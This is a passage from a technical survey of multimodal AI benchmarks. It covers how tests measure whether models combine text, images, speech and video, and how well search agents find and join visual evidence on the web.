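recovery ratio = (accuracy with one image − accuracy with text only) / (accuracy with all images − accuracy with text only)

If a model scores 40% with only the text, 55% with one image added and 70% with all the images, one image gives half of the total gain, a ratio of 0.5. Cho and colleagues averaged the one-image score over which image the model saw. Across 23 open models, the median ratio was 0.78 on the items they had removed and 0.18 on the items they kept.

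The averaging makes the 0.78 more striking. If an item has two images and only one contains the answer, a model that guesses when given the other should recover about half the gain. A ratio well above half suggests that either image alone was often enough. The ratio would be unstable for a model that gained little from the images, because its denominator would be close to zero.

A model might behave strangely when most of its images are grey rectangles, which are unnatural inputs. Cho and colleagues therefore repeated the test with images from other items instead. The ratios were 0.65 for removed items and 0.14 for kept ones, so the pattern doesn't depend on the grey images.

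Cho and colleagues also looked at wrong answers on items that need more than one image. For three models, between 75% and 85% of these answers matched an answer the model gave when it could see only one of the images. A wrong option picked at random would match 46% to 53% of the time, because a model can give a different answer for each image, and together these cover about half of the wrong options. Some matches could come from the item's wording, which is the same each time. When they excluded wrong answers that the model also gave without any images, 66% to 69% of the rest still matched, against 46% to 52% by chance.

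This is good evidence that single images influence the errors, but it doesn't show that the model ignored the others. A model that weighed all the images would produce the same pattern if several of them each made the same wrong option look plausible.

The benchmark built from the kept items, also called ASTERISM, has about 18,700 items, including 1,406 that Claude Fable 5 rewrote so that every option pairs evidence from different images. Reviewers judged that 98% of the rewritten items need more than one image. Some of the other items only require finding the right image among several, so a high score doesn't always mean that a model has combined facts from different images. On ASTERISM-Lite, 400 hard items that the researchers checked by hand, Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 scored 67.9%, Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash 64.1% and GPT-6 Astra 62.8%. The best open model, Qwen3.8-Flash-Next, scored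 60.7%. The researchers chose the items on which open models did worst, which probably exaggerates the gap between open and closed models.

Cho and colleagues also turned the idea into a training method. Reinforcement learning usually rewards a correct final answer, whether the model used one image or all of them. Their method compares the probability of each piece of the response given all the images with its probability given only the single image that best explains it. It then gives more credit to the pieces that need several images. On Qwen2.5-VL-7B, ordinary reinforcement learning raised the ASTERISM score from 40.7% to 41.7%, and the new method raised it to 46.7%. Its advantage was larger with all the images visible than with only one, so at least part of the improvement came from combining images.

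## Controlled tests that place each fact in a chosen modality, 2025 to 2026

Most of these measures take existing questions and estimate which sources each question needs. Researchers can avoid the estimate by starting with the facts an answer depends on and putting each fact into text, a picture or speech. For the train question, the facts are that the train is at platform 3 and that platform 3 has the 9:15 departure. Researchers could show the first in a photo and the second in a table, or put the first in a recorded announcement and the second in a chart. The question and answer stay the same, so a change in the score must come from how the facts are presented.

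### Six arrangements of invented facts

*Compose and Fuse* (Wang and colleagues, September 2025) uses facts such as "Erin is friendly", which a program generated by combining 42 subjects with 34 adjectives. Each fact is given as text, speech or a diagram. The rules for drawing conclusions, such as "Friendly person is purple", are always in text, and the model picks one of four conclusions. The researchers tested four open models with 5.6 to 8 billion parameters on 1,000 items per condition. The table shows the models' average accuracy in per cent for each of the six arrangements.

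| Arrangement | What the three sources contain | Picture only | Speech only | Text only | All three |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equivalence | "Erin is friendly" in each | 81.0 | 79.8 | 96.4 | 90.7 |
| Alternative | Friendly, purple and red, any of which makes Erin clean | 86.0 | 83.9 | 97.0 | 98.7 |
| Entailment | Bouncy, bright and friendly, which rules connect in a chain | 86.0 | 84.9 | 96.0 | 77.9 to 83.2 |
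| Independence | The useful fact in one, irrelevant facts in the others | 65.3 | 74.7 | 94.5 | 70.3 |
| Complementary | Friendly, purple and red, all of which Erin must be | 73.2 | 82.4 | 94.6 | 52.0 |
| Contradictory | Three facts that lead to three different options | | | | no right answer |

Models did better than with text alone only in the alternative arrangement, where reading any one source correctly was enough to answer. The gain was 1.7 points, with little room for more.

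In the entailment arrangement, accuracy was 7 to 13 points lower than when the model received only the last fact of the chain. Wang and colleagues conclude that models have trouble with reasoning chains that cross modalities, but their example doesn't require the model to combine facts. Under the written rules, bouncy people are bright, bright people are friendly and friendly people are purple, so any one of the three facts is enough to show that Erin is purple. The result is better evidence that extra material in other modalities distracts these models, even when it is true and relevant. The independence arrangement also supports this interpretation, since accuracy fell from 94.5% to 80.2% when the useful fact stayed in text but the irrelevant ones moved to pictures and speech.

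The complementary arrangement does require all three sources, and the models did worse on it than with any single modality. A model that needs three sources has three chances to misread one, so poor reading of pictures and speech could by itself push the score below the worst single-modality score. Wang and colleagues argue instead that if poor reading were the only problem, the score would lie between the best and worst single-modality scores. The wrong options also make each mistake more likely to lower the score. In the example, a model that misses one of the three facts reaches a specific wrong conclusion, because one rule says that a friendly, purple person who is not red is big.

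Multiplying a model's three single-modality scores gives a rough estimate of how it would score if misreading were its only source of error. Baichuan-Omni scored 30.2% against an estimate of 26%, and Phi-4 scored 79.1% against 65%, so misreading is enough to explain their errors. Qwen2.5-Omni scored 49.9% against about 85%, and MiniCPM-o scored 48.8% against about 62%, so these two models lost more than misreading explains.

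### Recognising first and reasoning second

Wang and colleagues tested whether three of the models could recognise the facts by asking which of four facts appeared in the input. The models were almost always right. They then split the independence task into two prompts. In the first, the model listed every fact in the picture, the recording and the text, and in the second, it applied the rules to its own list. Accuracy rose substantially for all three models. Wang and colleagues conclude that models can recognise facts and can reason, but struggle to do both in one step.

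The first prompt also converts everything into text, the modality in which these models reason best, so the improvement could come from the conversion instead of from separating the two steps. In *Same Content, Different Answers*, van Sprang, Samson and colleagues (2025) tested whether converting a picture into text helps in general. They gave 15 models the same questions as text, as a picture of the text, and as a mixture of the two. They counted only questions whose picture the model could transcribe perfectly, so poor reading could not explain a difference.

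OpenAI's GPT-5-mini gave the same answer in all three forms 90.7% of the time, the most of any model, while a version of Phi-4 did so only 14.9% of the time. On newly written equations, which no model could have memorised, Qwen2.5-VL-32B solved 87.2% from text and 75.2% from pictures. Asking models to transcribe the question first helped some of them, including GPT-5-mini and Phi-4, but lowered DeepSeek-VL2-Small's scores by about 13 points on two of the tests. Transcribing a question correctly is evidently not enough for a model to reason about it equally well.

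Cheng, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Text-Centric Post-Training for Omni-Modal Reasoning*, looked for the same gap in real videos. They wrote about 4,000 single-fact questions, on which nine open models averaged 94.7% accuracy. From the facts that all nine models got right, they built about 5,000 questions that combine facts from sound and picture. The models averaged 64.1% on two-hop questions and 62.3% on three-hop questions. Guessing would give 25%.

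Each single-fact question had four options, so a model could recognize a fact named in the question but overlook it in the video when nothing pointed to it. A wrong answer to a combined question could therefore come from overlooking a fact or from failing to join the facts. The length of the chain mattered surprisingly little. The models scored 62.3% on three hops, well above the roughly 53% that the two-hop score would imply, after allowing for guesses, if they failed independently at each hop. Most of the nine models are retrained versions of Qwen2.5-Omni, so they are likely to share its weaknesses. The newer and larger Qwen3-Omni scored 75.2% and 76.0%.

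Cheng and colleagues then trained Qwen2.5-Omni-7B on reasoning problems in text only. Its average over nine reasoning scores rose from 39.8 to 49.4. Training on sound and video instead raised the average to 47.4 and took more than twice as much computing time. This suggests that much of what the model lacked was general reasoning ability, not something specific to working across modalities. However, the nine scores include Daily-Omni and WorldSense, two tests whose questions models can often answer without the sound or the picture.

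### The same question in six orders

*OMHBench* (Kim, Bang and colleagues, 2025) addresses that weakness with questions that need text, an image and speech. The team, which includes all three builders of FCMR, started from real figures on companies, countries, city weather and foods. They split the figures into sets of three tables about the same ten things, with three different properties in each table. One table becomes a written report, another a chart and the third a conversation between synthetic voices. Letters replace the names of companies and other entities, so a model can't recall the figures from training.

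A simple question of this kind asks for the inventory of the company whose goodwill is 8,314. If goodwill is in the chart and inventory in the report, the model must go from image to text. OMHBench questions have three hops, one in each modality. Because any table can become any modality, each question has six versions that differ only in the order in which the model needs the sources. There are 6,144 versions in all. In half of them, the model always looks up one entity by a given figure, compares it with others to find a second entity, and retrieves a figure for that one. These are the scores on that half, in per cent:

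| Order in which the sources are needed | Gemini 2.5 Flash | Gemini 3 Flash | Qwen3-Omni 30B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Speech, image, text | 82.0 | 97.5 | 75.8 |
| Speech, text, image | 85.9 | 98.4 | 77.0 |
| Image, speech, text | 50.8 | 75.4 | 46.7 |
| Text, speech, image | 54.7 | 75.0 | 49.6 |
| Image, text, speech | 26.6 | 60.2 | 16.0 |
| Text, image, speech | 21.9 | 63.5 | 16.0 |
| Right in all six orders | 4.7 | 32.2 | 2.3 |

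Gemini 3 Flash, the best of the 13 models, almost always joined facts from three modalities correctly when speech came first. The answers are whole numbers and the questions aren't multiple choice, so it is very unlikely to have done this by guessing. This is much stronger evidence that a model combines modalities than a high score on an ordinary benchmark. But it answered only a third of the questions correctly in every one of the six orders of the modalities. If its errors in different orders had been independent, that figure would have been about 21%, so some questions were harder than others whatever the order.

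Kim and colleagues conclude that models have difficulty carrying an intermediate result into speech. The instructions for producing the conversations suggest a more specific problem, which is telling speakers apart by voice. In the financial example, each of three speakers first says which quantity they will report. They then read out figures in a random order without naming the quantity, so only the voice identifies it. When speech comes first, the question gives the figure, and the model only has to find which company the speakers were discussing when one of them said it. When speech comes last, the model already has the company but must choose among three figures by voice.

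The low scores with speech last may therefore largely reflect trouble telling speakers apart. That is unlikely to be the whole explanation, because the model also has to tell speakers apart when speech comes second, and it did better there. Part of that difference may arise because a comparison can come out right even if one of the figures is wrong. Recordings in which speakers name each quantity would show how much of the problem comes from telling speakers apart.

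The other half of the questions requires the model to select several entities and add up or average their figures. Gemini 3 Flash averaged 49.4% on these and answered only 8.6% correctly in all six orders. Even when the order of reasoning stayed the same, changing the order in which the model received the three sources changed accuracy by as much as 12.5 points, so Kim and colleagues randomised the source order.

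### What the same methods revealed about earlier tests

Kim and colleagues also checked five tests meant to require sound and vision: OmniBench, WorldSense, Daily-Omni, UNO-Bench and AV-SpeakerBench. With the pictures or the sound missing, Gemini 3 Flash could still solve about 70% to 80% of the items on these tests, but almost none on OMHBench.

Lucky guesses may inflate the figure for the older tests. The description suggests that an item counts as solvable if the model succeeds without the pictures or without the sound. If so, a model guessing among four options would "solve" 44% of the items. OMHBench has no answer options, so guessing hardly affects it. *EvaOmni* (Hu, Yao and colleagues, 2026) reports much lower figures for WorldSense. It found that 14.4% of the questions were answerable from the question and options alone, 14.2% from the sound alone and 15.7% from the video alone, which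 adds up to at most 44% of the questions. Both audits found shortcuts, but the share depends heavily on the model and on how the researchers count.

A second audit examined the direction of reasoning in tests of text and images. Questions in MuMuQA, a test about news articles and their photos, always go from image to text, as do those in FCMR. For example, to answer a MuMuQA-style question about what the government of the person with the grey tie did, a model must find the person in the photo and then look for the government's action in the article. In MultiModalQA, about twice as many questions go from image to text as from text to image.

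Kim and colleagues used a language model to reverse such questions, so that they name the government's action and ask for the colour of the tie. They tested models on sets of half original and half reversed questions, and accuracy fell by up to 18%. Accuracy on the reversed questions must therefore have fallen about twice as much as overall accuracy. A model's score on MuMuQA is weak evidence of whether it can go from a written fact to a visual detail.

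However, the reversal also makes the answer something visible, such as a colour or a position, and models may be worse at reading these than at finding a phrase in an article. OMHBench allows a cleaner comparison because it keeps the question and answer fixed across its six orders, but the kind of step done in each modality still changes.

### Answering questions about sound from the picture

When a musician plays the cello in a video, both the picture and the sound support the answer "yes" to "Is there a cello sound?", so a correct answer doesn't show which one the model used. *Seeing What Should Be Heard* (Ma and Lin, 2026) separated the two by swapping sounds between paired music clips that have different answers to the same question, and tested all four combinations of picture and sound.

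For each combination, they measured how strongly the model preferred one answer to the other. The measure is the logarithm of the probability of "yes" minus that of "no", so a positive number favours "yes". Here is a made-up example:

| | Cello sound | Trumpet sound |
|---|---|---|
| Picture of a cello | 3 | 0 |
| Picture of a trumpet | 1 | −2 |

Changing the sound from cello to trumpet lowers the preference by 3 in both rows, and changing the picture lowers it by 2 in both columns. In general, the sound effect E(sound) is the average change over the two pictures, and the picture effect E(picture) is the average change over the two sounds. The shortcut index is the picture's share of the total:

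shortcut index = |E(picture)| / (|E(sound)| + |E(picture)|)

In the example it is 2 / (3 + 2) = 0.4. It should be 0 for a question about sound and 1 for a question about the picture.

On sound questions, the index was about 0.5 for the two model families tested, Qwen2.5-Omni and MiniCPM-o, meaning the picture influenced the answer about as much as the sound did. When picture and sound disagreed, one Qwen-based model's written answers followed the sound only 43.1% of the time. Rewarding correct answers in training did not remove this reliance on the picture. Picture and sound usually agree in natural clips, so an answer based on the picture earns the same reward as one based on the sound.

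Ma and Lin then trained the Qwen-based model on all four combinations, with the correct answer always following the modality named in the question. On held-out questions, the index fell by 59.9%, from 0.56 to 0.22, and answers followed the sound 13.7 points more often when the two disagreed. The benefit carried over to a dataset of everyday sounds not used in training.

Using the picture isn't always a mistake. Someone who can barely hear a recording could sensibly guess from a cello on the screen. The index also measures only the relative influence of the two sources, so a model that barely reacts to either can have an index of 0.5. But these models did react to the picture, and the swapped clips show when that reaction overrides the sound.

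### When the sources disagree

One arrangement in Compose and Fuse shows which modality a model favours by having each modality support a different answer. Qwen2.5-Omni chose the speech answer most often (44.6%), while MiniCPM-o and Phi-4 most often chose the text answer (49.0% and 46.1%). Baichuan-Omni chose the picture's answer 49.0% of the time and the text's 33.7%, although it reasoned much better from text, so a model's preference was a poor guide to which source it could use best.

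Lee, Yoon and Kim (2026), in *Same Semantics, Different Outcome*, examined 13 models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.4 and Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5. They first established what a model believed, then gave it a passage that contradicted the belief, either as text or as a picture of the same text. In another test, they gave it a text and a picture that contradicted both its belief and each other. They measured how often the model consistently gave the picture's answer and how often the text's, and computed a gap:

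gap = 100 × (picture rate − text rate) / (picture rate + text rate)

A model that follows the picture on 40% of questions and the text on 20% has a gap of 33. Positive numbers mean that the model favours the picture. These are some of the gaps on one of the two datasets, ConflictQA:

| Model | Picture or text alone | Both, picture first | Both, text first |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 42.9 | 79.4 | 84.6 |
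| GPT-5.4 | 15.3 | 1.8 | 63.4 |
| Qwen3-Omni | 1.6 | −38.2 | 79.3 |
| InternVL3-8B | −1.3 | −93.0 | 58.8 |
| LLaVA-v1.6-34B | −5.3 | −81.6 | −85.7 |

Claude favoured pictures and LLaVA favoured text in either order, but several open models mostly followed whichever source came last. The preferred modality switched with the order for 8 of the 13 models on ConflictQA and for 6 on the other dataset. GPT-5.4's gap between the modalities moved from almost nothing to 63 when the text came first. The gap can exaggerate small differences when a model rarely follows either source, but shifts this large mean that the order of two documents can decide an answer.

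Lai and Huang (2026), in *Do Multimodal LLMs See Before They Read?*, tested conflicts between image and text in which the image was right. They paired each of 499 images of strange scenes with a false sentence describing what one would normally expect. GPT-5.1 scored 26.3% on questions about the images when given no text and 7.9% when given the false sentence, even though the prompt told it to prioritize the image. It scored 84.2% when it first described the image without seeing the sentence and then received both the description and the sentence.

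Part of the improvement came from working in two stages. When the model worked in the same two stages but saw the sentence from the start, it scored 63.7%, so hiding the sentence added about 20 points. The second prompt also told the model to trust its description over the text if it was confident, which is always good advice in this set. The two-stage method lowered Qwen3-VL-Instruct's score to 68.0%, from 77.8% when it saw the image and sentence together.

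The drop to 7.9% depended partly on how the sentences were written. Google's Gemini 3 Flash wrote the original ones. When GPT-4o wrote new false sentences for 100 of the images, GPT-5.1 scored 68.0% when given both image and sentence. A single figure for how easily text misleads a model may therefore depend on the text as much as on the model.

### Control and realism

Controlled tests are easier to interpret than ordinary benchmarks because models can't have memorised the facts and researchers know where each one is. But the pictures in Compose and Fuse are diagrams with words on them, so a model that reads the words needs no other visual judgement. OMHBench uses charts and synthetic speech, and each question follows a fixed chain of three steps. Real questions often depend on a gesture, a tone of voice, or a detail that nobody listed as a fact.

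Wang and colleagues checked one of their six arrangements, equivalence, on IsoBench, a set of problems that exist both as text and as pictures, such as graphs and board positions. Their models averaged 66.2% with text, 58.7% with pictures and 63.6% with both. In their own equivalence test, repeating a fact in other modalities also lowered the average below text alone. They did not check the other five arrangements this way because they found no existing benchmark that supported them.

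Newer tests of real videos seem to require both sound and picture. In *OmniReasoning* (2026), three advanced models did better with both than with either alone, regardless of the length of the reasoning chain. In *OmniAssistBench* (2026), four models, including Gemini 3 Pro, generally lost accuracy without the picture, but on some tasks they lost little without sound.

Hu and colleagues tried to bring some of the control of artificial tests to real videos. For *EvaOmni*, published in November 2026, people wrote 1,027 questions about 392 videos and marked when the necessary sounds and images occur. A model must give the answer and the times of the evidence in each modality. For each modality, the overlap is the time shared by the model's answer and the marked times, divided by the total time they cover together. The stricter of the two combined scores is the smaller of the two overlaps, or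 zero if the answer is wrong.

Suppose the relevant sound lasts from second 10 to second 20 and the model gives 12 to 22. The two intervals share 8 seconds and together cover 12, so the overlap is 67%. If the relevant image appears from 30 to 40 and the model gives 30 to 60, the overlap is 33%. The answer's score is 33%, the lower of the two. A more lenient score counts any marked piece of evidence that the model's times touch, so this answer would get full marks.

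Gemini 3.7 Flash did best among 24 models. It answered 79.4% of the questions correctly and scored 70.8% on the lenient measure and 35.1% on the strict one, where human experts scored 94.3%. The small drop from 79.4% to 70.8% suggests that its correct answers usually came with roughly the right moments, although a model could also get a small drop by naming most of the video. The large drop to 35.1% is harder to interpret, because a model may use a sound to reach its answer and still report inaccurately when it occurred.

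On these tests, newer models have closed part of the gap. Gemini 2.0 Flash averaged 21.6% on the easier half of OMHBench, and Gemini 3 Flash averaged 78.3%. The newer model's near-perfect scores with speech first show that it can combine three sources. Most of the clearest failures to combine sources come from open models with 30 billion parameters or fewer. But the best model still got many of the same OMHBench questions wrong when the order of the sources changed. On the hardest of the three levels in EvaOmni, which involve several pieces of evidence or several steps, Gemini 3.7 Flash answered 79.1% correctly and scored 12.3% on the strict measure.

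## Agents that search the open web for text and images, 2024 to 2026

In a controlled test, researchers decide which source holds each fact, but on the open web a model has to find the facts before it can combine them. Multimodal models do this as agents, which means they choose an action, such as a search, and use the result to choose the next one. Most searches of fixed collections, by contrast, ran only once, with the question as the query.

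### One question, step by step

Zhang, Su and colleagues (2026) gave their agent five tools in *VisBrowse-Bench*. Text search returns the titles, snippets and addresses of web pages. Image search takes a written query and returns pictures. Reverse image search takes a picture and returns similar ones, with the pages they appear on. A cropping tool cuts out part of a picture. A page reader passes a web page to a language model, which summarises the content relevant to the agent's question. The agent makes one tool call per turn and must answer within 15 turns.

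One of their questions comes with a photo that has a gray SUV in its upper left corner. The SUV's brand launched a new collection in August 2023, and the question is what colour tie the brand's ambassador wears on the poster for his 2025 world tour. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 went about it like this:

1. It cropped the corner of the photo, cropped again around the badge, and recognised the logo of the carmaker Changan.
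2. A reverse image search returned pictures of the Changan CS75 Plus, which confirmed the brand.
3. A text search for Changan's ambassador and a world tour found nothing useful. Another showed that Changan had launched a brand called Qiyuan in August 2023.
4. After several more text searches, it learned that the singer Jay Chou is Qiyuan's ambassador and that his tour is called Carnival.
5. An image search returned posters for the tour.
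6. Instead of examining a poster, it sent the address of one to the page reader. The summary mentioned a blue brocade jacket but no tie.
7. It reasoned that the tie would match the jacket and answered "blue". The tie is black.

The model identified the car, the brand and the singer, and failed only at looking at the last picture. It scored zero, the same as an agent that never recognised the car. It would have earned full marks if it had guessed that the tie was black without seeing it.

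Search mattered much less on another question, which Claude answered correctly. The question starts from a poster for *Iron Man* and leads through one of its actors to a 2023 film, then asks who played the character in black in a lakeside scene. Before its first web search, Claude cropped the image once, recognised Robert Downey Jr., remembered that he was in *Oppenheimer*, and named Tom Conti, who plays Einstein. It spent most of its remaining turns checking that Einstein is the one in the darker coat.

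### The fault each new test set out to fix

MMSearch (2024) has 300 questions, 171 of them with a picture. According to *VisSearch-Bench* (Wu, Nie and colleagues, 2026), MMSearch scores the final answer and, separately, the stages of the search, from rewriting the query to ranking and summarising the results. Zhang and colleagues object that in MMSearch an agent can often submit the picture to a reverse image search, read off the name of what it shows, and do the rest in text. BrowseComp-VL (2025) requires longer text searches but does not change this.

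Two other tests from 2025 relied more on images. MMSearch-Plus has 311 questions that require linking small visual details to events, dates or venues. MM-BrowseComp has 224 questions, and the evidence may include images and videos that the agent has to find. Its strict score requires the agent to complete a checklist of reasoning steps as well as give the right answer. *BrowseComp-V3* (2026) argues that key evidence in both tests is often in videos or documents that search tools can't reach. A wrong answer may therefore reflect the limits of the tools more than those of the model.

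BrowseComp-V3 has 300 questions, and its makers required all the evidence to be publicly searchable. For each question, annotators recorded a complete search path and divided it into sub-goals, so that an agent can earn partial credit:

process score = sub-goals achieved / sub-goals required

If the sub-goals of the tie question were the car's brand, the 2023 launch, the singer and the colour, Claude's process score would be 75%.

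Zhang and colleagues made a different criticism of MMSearch-Plus and VDR-Bench, a test from February 2026. In both, the agent has to look closely at the picture it is given, but once it has a name, it does the rest of the search in text. Each of the 169 questions in VisBrowse-Bench requires at least three hops and two pieces of visual evidence.

Hou, Gu and colleagues (2026) argue in *InterLV-Search* that even in VisBrowse-Bench and BrowseComp-V3, the images an agent finds mostly come at the end of a search. A tour poster, for example, supplies a colour that no later step depends on. In many of InterLV-Search's 2,061 questions, an image found partway through determines what to search for next. Another 340 questions require the agent to compare several things and then follow up only the one that meets a condition.

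In VisSearch-Bench, which appeared in November 2026, Wu and colleagues argue that the number of image searches an agent makes doesn't show whether it connected the results. Some of their 204 tasks require the agent to find every item in a catalogue that meets a visual condition. Others require it to tell apart things that look nearly identical, or to use the order of objects in a picture to decide where to search.

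People who make a new test have a reason to find fault with older ones, and their assessments don't always agree. BrowseComp-V3's comparison table lists MMSearch-Plus as involving reasoning over several images, while VisBrowse-Bench's table lists it as involving no reasoning across images. New tests also differ in the evidence they use. BrowseComp-V3 avoids video so that others can repeat the test, while HyperBrowseComp, published in October 2026, uses video more than any other non-text source. Running models without some of their tools is a better way to check claims about what a test requires.

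### The VDR-Bench audit

Zeng, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Vision-DeepResearch Benchmark*, did this for five older tests before introducing their own, VDR-Bench. They ran each model with no search, with a reverse image search on the whole picture, with text search, and with both. They also replaced the picture with a description written by a large Qwen model and ran the question with and without text search. These are the scores of Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, in per cent:

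| Test | Picture, no search | Picture, whole-image search | Picture, text search | Picture, both searches | Description, no search | Description, text search |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SimpleVQA | 69.7 | 75.3 | 67.3 | 74.7 | 54.0 | 54.7 |
| LiveVQA | 60.3 | 64.3 | 72.7 | 76.3 | 46.3 | 56.0 |
| FVQA | 60.7 | 66.7 | 69.3 | 75.7 | 37.3 | 43.0 |
| BrowseComp-VL | 43.1 | 42.6 | 49.9 | 52.9 | 38.1 | 43.9 |
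| MMSearch | 39.8 | 50.3 | 57.3 | 69.6 | 28.1 | 33.3 |
| VDR-Bench | 8.2 | 9.8 | 5.4 | 10.6 | 4.6 | 5.2 |

Zeng and colleagues conclude that many questions in the older tests don't require a visual search. On SimpleVQA, Gemini answered almost 70% of the questions with no search at all, and on MMSearch text search helped it more than image search did. They also conclude that image search is unrealistically easy in these tests, because a single search with the whole picture often returns a near-copy whose title names what the picture shows.

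The evidence for the first conclusion is weaker than it appears, because the text-search runs still included the picture. Gemini could recognise a building by sight and then look up its architect. A good text-search score therefore shows that the model didn't need to search for images, but not that it could answer without seeing one. The runs with descriptions don't show this either, because, as on MMDocRAG, a description passes on visual facts. No run withheld both the picture and its description. On MMSearch, replacing the picture with a description lowered Gemini's text-search score from 57.3% to 33.3%, so the picture itself mattered a great deal.

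Another result suggests that some of the older questions do require both kinds of search. When Zeng and colleagues tested a smaller model, Qwen3-VL-30B, on MMSearch, image search alone raised its score by 17.6 points, text search alone by 22.2, and the two together by 48.0. The combined gain exceeded the sum of the separate gains on all five older tests. That would happen if the model had to use one search to identify what the picture showed before using the other to look up a fact.

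The strongest support for the audit comes from Tongyi-DeepResearch, a model that can't process images. Given only a description of the image, it scored 14.6% on MMSearch. Text search raised this to 45.0%, more than Gemini scored from the image without searching. For many of these questions, a model therefore needs only text search once another model has described the image.

Zeng and colleagues built VDR-Bench's 2,000 questions from pictures containing several recognisable things. Annotators cropped out objects, logos, landmarks or people and ran an image search on each crop. They kept the crops whose subjects would be hard to identify by searching with the whole picture. A program then lengthened the questions by following links in a database of facts, for example from a logo to the company's headquarters. Whole-image search raises scores on VDR-Bench only from 8.2% to 9.8%, but the annotators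 selected for this small effect, so it isn't independent evidence that the test measures visual search better.

Searching with crops helped more, with Gemini reaching 16.2% using cropped-image and text search. Instructing it to crop repeatedly at different scales and check the results raised its score to 30.0%. The same instruction raised GPT-5's score by 7.4 points to 26.6%, and the largest Qwen model's by 6.2 points to 27.4%. Without the instruction, the Qwen model scored higher than Gemini, GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4. Zeng and colleagues call this lazy search, arguing that models that know a lot tend to reason from what they know and search too little. Gemini's large gain fits this explanation, because the instruction gave it no new tools or knowledge.

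Each VDR-Bench question comes with a recorded chain of the things an agent needs to identify. On a smaller subset of the benchmark, Gemini's searches covered the chain for 13.0% of the questions, but it answered 18.8% correctly. At least three in ten of its correct answers therefore came without the searches the question was supposed to require. The proportion is nearly the same for GPT-5, which covered the chain for 14.0% of the questions and answered 20.4% correctly.

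### HyperBrowseComp

In *HyperBrowseComp*, Aji, Ramadhan and colleagues (2026) aimed for questions hard enough to remain useful as a test. Native or highly proficient speakers wrote 423 questions in 13 languages. One in German describes a YouTuber who drives through a city in a truck-driving game and remarks that the developers put a speed-limit sign in the right place but got the pavement wrong. A bank stands near the corresponding spot in the real city. The question is which of the bank's continuing businesses had the second-highest operating profit in its remuneration report for 2010. The agent has to find the moment in the video, locate the street on a map, identify the bank and read a table in a financial report.

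A second annotator checked every question. If more than one answer fitted a question, its author added a detail that ruled out the others without making the search easier, such as a book having exactly 13 illustrations of cats.

Aji and colleagues tested 500 candidate questions on seven models without internet access to screen out those that models could answer from memory. At least one model answered 121 of them correctly. They removed the 54 that two or more models got right and another 23 whose answers were too specific to be lucky guesses. They kept the other 44, so at least one model had answered about one in ten of the remaining questions without searching. The seven models included two of Google's that they later tested with search, but none of the GPT-5.6 models, so the filter may have removed more of the questions Gemini could answer from memory than of those GPT-5.6 could.

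The researchers count eight modalities, including calculation, which is a skill rather than a form of information. About 64% of the questions need something other than text. Video is involved in 39.0% of them, scanned or PDF documents in 29.8% and images in 18.4%.

When the models used their own companies' search tools, Gemini 3.7 Flash did best, at 31.68%, followed by Gemini 3.1 Pro at 25.53% and GPT-5.6 Sol at 19.15%. None of the five models correctly answered 244 of the questions (57.68%), and only one model correctly answered each of another 49.

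The ranking changed when Aji and colleagues replaced the companies' search tools with a common one, Exa. GPT-5.6 Sol rose to 26.71% and took the lead, while Gemini 3.7 Flash fell to 22.22%. They suggest that Google's models are closely adapted to Google Search and YouTube, which would be a large advantage on a test that uses so much video. Gemini's lead with its own tools may therefore have more to do with access to the evidence than with combining it. The 57.68% would probably also be lower if it counted the runs with Exa, which gave GPT-5.6 Sol 32 more correct answers. The five models don't include GPT-6 Astra, Gemini 4 or any Anthropic model, so the best score for late 2026 is probably higher.

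Aji and colleagues gave 30 of the questions to native speakers of Indonesian, Thai and Vietnamese, who could browse the web but not use a language model. They answered 15 correctly, in a median time of 55 minutes, and Gemini 3.7 Flash answered 13 correctly. Only eight questions were answered correctly by both the speakers and the model. The sample is small, but the results suggest that people and models find different questions hard, and that few people would do well on the whole test.

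### How much of each score needs a search

In *TOOLSMITH*, Sun, Huang and colleagues (2026) ran the same agents on six of these tests in November 2026. Their system examines an agent's failures and writes new tools for it, which added one to three points to GPT-5's average scores. The table gives the highest score on each test from any study in this section, and the same model's score without searching.

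| Test | Model | No search | With search | Share of score reached without search |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMSearch | Gemini 2.5 Pro | 39.8 | 69.6 | 57% |
| BrowseComp-VL | GPT-5 | 42.1 | 53.9 | 78% |
| MM-BrowseComp | GPT-5 | 8.6 | 29.2 | 30% |
| MMSearch-Plus | GPT-5 | 14.8 | 27.7 | 53% |
| VDR-Bench, subset | Vision-DeepResearch-30B | 4.8 | 37.8 | 13% |
| BrowseComp-V3 | GPT-5.2 | 6.0 | 39.1 | 15% |
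| VisBrowse-Bench | GPT-5 | 28.4 | 50.9 | 56% |
| InterLV-Search, open web | Gemini 3.1 Pro | 17.2 | 46.5 | 37% |
| HyperBrowseComp | Gemini 3.7 Flash | not reported | 31.7 | not known |
| VisSearch-Bench | Kimi K3 | 5.9 | 26.5 | 22% |

The values in the last column are lower for BrowseComp-V3 and InterLV-Search partly because these tests exclude questions that strong models could answer without searching. Sun and colleagues used only the questions with pictures. GPT-5 dates from 2025, so newer models would probably score higher on the older tests. Vision-DeepResearch-30B is a special case because the VDR-Bench team helped train it for this kind of search.

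Scores from different studies are hard to compare, even on the same test. GPT-5 scored 49.1% on VisBrowse-Bench with Sun and colleagues' standard tools, while the newer GPT-5.2 scored 28.4% in Zhang and colleagues' own agent. GPT-5 also scored higher without any tools, at 28.4% against 14.8% for GPT-5.2. The studies used different prompts and different models to judge the answers. Much of the gap must come from one or both of these differences, or from the amount of reasoning allowed.

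Refusals also affect the scores. On MMSearch, GPT-5 scored 56.1% with the standard tools, while Qwen3-VL-32B, a much smaller open model, scored 62.6%. Sun and colleagues report that GPT-5 often declined to identify people in pictures, and refusals count as wrong answers.

### Memory, search, perception and combination

An agent can answer a question on one of these tests correctly by recalling information, choosing a good search, reading an image accurately, combining several facts, or some mixture of these. Researchers can partly separate these factors if they recorded what the agent needed to find.

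Running the model without tools gives a first estimate of what memory contributes, but a model can also remember part of a chain and search for the rest. For two of InterLV-Search's three levels, Hou and colleagues knew which image held the answer and checked whether the agent's last search had returned it among the top five results. On the second level, which uses a fixed collection of pictures, Gemini 3.1 Pro found the image for 35.6% of the questions. It answered 73.8% of these correctly, and 23.5% of the questions for which it didn't find the image. The two groups together give its overall score:

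0.356 × 73.8% + 0.644 × 23.5% = 41.3%

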